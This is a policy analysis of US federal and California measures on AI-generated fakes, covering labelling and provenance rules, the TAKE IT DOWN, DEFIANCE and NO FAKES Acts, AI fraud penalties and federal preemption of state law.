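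The AI Labeling Act would forbid anyone from deceiving others by knowingly adding false provenance information, evading the rules by knowingly distributing unlabelled AI content for financial benefit, or selling tools designed and promoted for removing labels deceptively. Researchers who remove labels in good faith to test them would be exempt. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue violators, and statutory damages could reach $25,000 per violation.

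None of these three bans clearly applies to someone who crops the visible label out of the mayor's picture, removes the hidden record and posts the picture for free to damage the mayor. That person has not added false information, made money or sold a tool. The mayor couldn't sue under the bill in any case, because the only private parties it allows to sue are AI developers and platforms harmed by a violation. A victim would still have to rely on defamation law or a statute aimed at the particular harm.

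### Speech and cost

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they reasonably relate to preventing deception and are not too burdensome. A "Made with AI" label is factual enough, but the ruling concerned advertising, and most AI pictures are not advertisements. Mandatory disclosure is disputed even in advertising, where the industry opposed a California law on AI-generated performers, saying it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

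A visible label can also spoil the speech it labels. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes that required parody videos to carry a notice in text as large as any other text on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, argued successfully that the notice would leave no room for the video. Schatz's bill has no such size requirement, and obvious satire would fall outside its definition. But deadpan satire depends on looking real for a moment, and the generator would still have to label it.

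Supporters of the bill reply that disclosure protects the audience. In *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from the Office of Senator Curtis, the National Association of Voice Actors points out that software already clones its members' voices without telling listeners. That is a good reason to require some disclosure, though not necessarily a visible label on every realistic image. A hidden record avoids much of the speech objection because it leaves the picture looking as its maker intended, while people can still check its origin. But platforms have to make that check easy, so California's rules for platforms matter more now that the state has dropped visible labels.

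Cost is a bigger problem for small developers than for large ones. Morgan Lewis reported in August that California's penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. At that rate, a student who released an image generator with few users and left it non-compliant for a month could owe about $150,000. Before SB 1000, a system with so few users would have been exempt.

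The law eases the burden by letting a developer direct users to another company's verification tool instead of building one, and the C2PA standard is open for anyone to use. But California could have lowered the threshold instead of removing it. A fake from an obscure generator can do as much damage as one from a famous company, and if small developers were exempt, a forger would choose one of their generators. But a forger can also choose an open-weight model and switch the record off, so covering every small developer adds less protection than it appears to.

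## What has Congress done about the harms the report named?

A label can help viewers judge a fake sexual image, but the image still hurts the person it depicts, and someone who has lost savings to a cloned voice needs the money back. The task force advised Congress to address demonstrable injuries like these. In the two years since, Congress has passed one major law that does so, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images. Bills on victims' lawsuits and digital replicas have got further in the Senate than in the House, where members have also proposed heavier penalties for AI-assisted fraud. Any of these bills will lapse if it doesn't become law before 3 January 2027.

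| Measure | Who bears the duty | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who post intimate images; platforms | Prison or fines; removal within 48 hours; FTC penalties | Law since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or solicit sexual forgeries | Damages of up to $250,000, plus legal fees | Passed the Senate in January 2026; no House vote by September |
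| NO FAKES Act | Distributors, platforms and makers of tools designed for unauthorised replicas | Damages and removal | Cleared a Senate committee in June 2026; blocked on the floor in September |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | People who use AI to commit fraud or impersonate officials | Heavier criminal penalties | Bill; similar provisions in a June 2026 draft |

### Intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent, whether the image is real or fake. A fake counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three years for images of minors. Threatening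 to publish such an image is also a crime.

This is close to what the task force recommended, because the offence depends on consent and injury rather than on the use of AI. It also fits the student who sends friends a fake nude of a classmate and admits that an app made it. The admission would be a poor defence, since the test is whether the picture looks real. Psychological harm is enough to count as injury.

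The act's other main rule, in force since 19 May 2026, requires platforms that host users' posts to offer a way to report these images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of the agency's advice to victims, explains that the duty extends to copies and that victims can report a platform that misses the deadline. The act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, so a victim may need to send a new request if someone crops the picture and posts it again.

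In the task force's terms, Congress has assigned responsibilities to content producers and distributors, but neither rule places a duty on the AI developer whose software made the image.

The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In May 2026, as the removal duty took effect, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters impose no penalty and don't show how often platforms meet the deadline. Victims can't sue a platform under the act, so they depend on the FTC to pursue one that ignores them.

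The main criticism of the act is that its removal system is easy to abuse. Before it passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could use bad-faith requests to get lawful content taken down. Requests take little effort. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one website's instructions for complying, requires a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a brief good-faith statement that it appeared without consent. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object. A platform with 48 hours to decide therefore has good reason to remove a doubtful picture. For example, an adult performer could have a lawful picture removed because a former partner falsely claims that the performer didn't agree to its publication.

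Supporters reply that delay does more damage. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored the act, often cites Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nudes of her and her friends in 2023. Snapchat left the images up for months and, by Cruz's account, removed them only after his office intervened. During such a delay, anyone can save the images and post them elsewhere, so later removal achieves much less.

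That is a convincing case for a short deadline, but not for the lack of an appeal. Congress could keep the 48-hour rule and let the person who posted a picture appeal after it is removed. The victim would still get quick relief, and the performer could show consent.

### A claim for victims

The task force's last recommendation was to make sure victims have the tools they need. Removing the content is one of them, but it doesn't pay for therapy, a lawyer or a change of school. Since 2022, federal law has let victims sue the people responsible for disclosing real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to victims of sexual deepfakes.

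The House version would let victims sue for up to $250,000 plus attorney fees, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 3562*. Judges could let them use a pseudonym and file documents under seal. Without these protections, someone who sued over a fake nude might draw more attention to it.

The DEFIANCE Act also covers conduct that the criminal offence misses. According to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates in Calling to Pass DEFIANCE* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, victims could sue people who produce or distribute forgeries, or solicit and receive them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing forgeries and threatening to publish them, so a student who paid someone else to make an image of a classmate and never posted it would probably escape prosecution, but the classmate could sue under the DEFIANCE Act.

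However, a right to sue helps only if the victim can identify the person responsible and that person can afford to pay. Someone posting anonymously from abroad may be neither identifiable nor able to pay, and a sixteen-year-old usually can't pay. The bill covers the individuals involved but not the company whose software they used. This omission was obvious in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women in photographs. The same corporate group ran both the image generator and the platform.

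The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, and the House received it the same day and held it at the desk (kept it without sending it to a committee), according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The separate House version has been with the Judiciary Committee since May 2025. According to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor.

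### Voice and likeness

In its intellectual property chapter, the task force suggested nationwide protection for a person's identity. The NO FAKES Act would provide it by giving everyone a federal property right in their own voice and visual likeness. The bill would help people whom the law on intimate images doesn't cover. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Blackburn's office, gives the example of a Baltimore high school principal. The school's athletic director used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist comments. The recording wasn't sexual and the principal wasn't a professional singer, but the bill would apply because someone distributed a replica of his voice without permission.

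The bill gives each of the task force's three groups some responsibility. Anyone who distributes an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would a platform that knowingly hosts one. The bill would also prohibit products and services "primarily designed" to make such replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). That would presumably include a voice-cloning app marketed as a way to impersonate other people, but probably not a general-purpose generator. Many AI developers would therefore have no obligations under this rule, which may help explain why OpenAI supports the bill.

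The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, but a platform might remove exempt works anyway, because it risks more by leaving up an unauthorised deepfake than by removing a lawful one. Roll Call reports that a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove deepfakes could owe as much as $750,000 for each unauthorised work. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that this liability would encourage platforms to remove lawful content.

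The sponsors responded to concerns like these by letting people contest a removal, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't do, but the procedure is demanding. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, people who want their material back must sign a statement in front of a notary, give their address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of the federal courts. The platform then sends a copy to the complainant and may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim that the removal was a mistake could owe $25,000 or more.

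If the candidate in the satirical video complained ten days before the election and the platform took the video down, it could not return until after the vote, even if it was plainly a parody. Its maker would also have to give the candidate a home address or another working address, which few anonymous satirists would do for one joke. The same rule would help against a deceptive copy of the video, because the candidate could ask for its removal without waiting for a defamation case. But the platform has to tell the two apart quickly, and it risks much more by keeping a video up than by removing it.

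The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call lists Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla among those who raised concerns, mostly about free speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Blackburn's office, calls the vote unanimous, which makes the senators sound more enthusiastic than they were.

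Those concerns stopped the bill three months later. On 30 September, its main Republican supporter, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that Trump shares. Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic sponsor, replied that it had already gone through hearings, technical review and a committee vote.

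Cruz has a point about satire, but his own law gives platforms a similar reason to remove too much, and it offers no appeal. He could answer that a sexual image posted without consent is rarely satire, while an imitation of a politician's voice often is. That difference justifies stronger protection for speech in the NO FAKES Act, such as a faster appeal that people can use without revealing their address to the complainant. Congress could make both changes without abandoning the bill.

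A bill blocked in this way can still pass. In 2024 the Democrat Cory Booker objected to Cruz's own request to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, and passed it again in the next Congress. The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act have much less time left in the current Congress.

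### Fraud and impersonation

Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, both task force members, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would increase penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud or impersonate federal officials. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included similar provisions in a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

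The draft would raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering from $1 million to $2 million and increase penalties when the offender uses AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would also add penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials. The First Amendment is unlikely to block either provision, since *Alvarez* left laws on fraud and impersonation intact.

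A heavier sentence for using AI is harder to reconcile with the task force's view that AI fakery is not inherently worse than older forms of fakery. On that view, a thief who hires a talented impressionist should face the same penalty as one who clones a voice. The strongest argument for treating them differently is scale, since software can make thousands of calls at once and an impressionist can make only one. But a court could account for scale by considering the number of victims or the amount stolen, whatever software the thief used.

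Higher penalties also do little about a caller the police never find, or who lives in a country that won't extradite. They put no new duty on the platforms that carry fake celebrity endorsements, although investment scams made up most of the AI-related losses the FBI counted in 2025. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to change its impersonation rule, or act in some other way, to deal with advertising systems that may help spread these scams. Such a rule might prevent more losses than a larger fine, because a platform can stop an advertisement before anyone sends money.

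The draft also includes a little support for authentication. It would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, whose jobs would include supporting tools for detecting synthetic content. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, but that money would also have to cover its work on setting security standards, evaluating AI systems and licensing auditors. The section-by-section summary lists no general duty to label AI content or attach provenance records.

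Obernolte's next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was narrower and dealt with the most advanced AI models. By September it was competing for time in the House, which had not brought any AI bill to the floor. Even if it passed, it would only indirectly help a principal whose voice had been cloned, because voice cloning doesn't require the most advanced models.

### The effect on state labelling laws

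California's rules matter a good deal because there is no federal labelling duty, but the draft Great American AI Act could weaken them. It would override state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would leave in place laws that apply generally, common law claims such as defamation, and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

Most of California's rules look safe under that wording. A platform that displays a provenance record isn't developing a model, and neither is a company that makes a camera. The rule that AI developers must embed a hidden record is less clearly safe. The state could argue that this rule regulates deployment, because it applies only to systems the public can use. A developer could reply that complying means changing how it builds the system.

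The answer might depend on how a company marks its pictures. Attaching a signed record to each picture a finished model produces is part of deployment, while training the model to put a watermark in every picture is part of development. It would be odd for federal law to protect the first method and threaten the second, especially since a watermark trained into a model can be harder to switch off than one added afterwards. California's law does not require companies to train watermarks into their models, so the state would have the better argument, but a company facing daily penalties would have a strong reason to test that argument in court.

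California's restriction on websites that offer AI models for download would be even harder to classify. Hosting a model isn't the same as developing it, but the rule is meant to influence what developers put in their models. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence that protects state laws on labels and provenance. Without that sentence, a company that won in court could stop attaching provenance records in California and would have no federal duty to replace them.

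The bills on individual harms treat state law differently. The DEFIANCE Act would let states keep or adopt protections at least as strong as its own, according to PolicyRisk's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The NO FAKES Act would override future state laws on digital replicas, so victims in states that have not yet passed one may not benefit from a later state law. NetChoice objects that the bill still would not create a uniform national standard. The task force left Congress to choose between approaches like these, and Congress has so far proposed several of them.

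### Did the report influence these measures?

Most of these bills did not originate with the report. Cruz's bill on intimate images dates from 2024, and the Senate passed it two weeks before the task force reported. The Senate also passed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024. Manatt traces the NO FAKES Act to a 2023 discussion draft. The task force may well have taken ideas for the report from bills that members already knew.

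The report could still have helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the NO FAKES Act, but both had sponsors outside the task force, including María Salazar and Madeleine Dean, who led both bills in the House. According to the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, the White House's National AI Framework also recommended the NO FAKES Act.

The evidence that the report influenced legislation is stronger for bills that task force members wrote after it was published. These include Lieu and Dunn's fraud bill, the broad package that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026, and Obernolte's later proposals. Shared authorship is still weak evidence, because members who cared about fraud in 2024 would probably have cared about it in 2025 without writing a report. The summary of the Great American AI Act mentions the task force's recommendations once, in a section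 on AI literacy that supports programmes for teaching computer science and training teachers. It does not cite them for the provisions on fraud or detection.

The DEFIANCE Act is a good test of how much the task force's members could achieve. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, who lead the bill in the House, both served on the task force, and FastDemocracy's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* lists Lieu and Brittany Pettersen, another task force member, among the cosponsors. The bill has bipartisan support, addresses a well-documented harm and would give victims one of the tools the task force said they needed. The Senate has passed it in two successive Congresses, but as of September 2026 the House, which commissioned the report, had still not voted on it.
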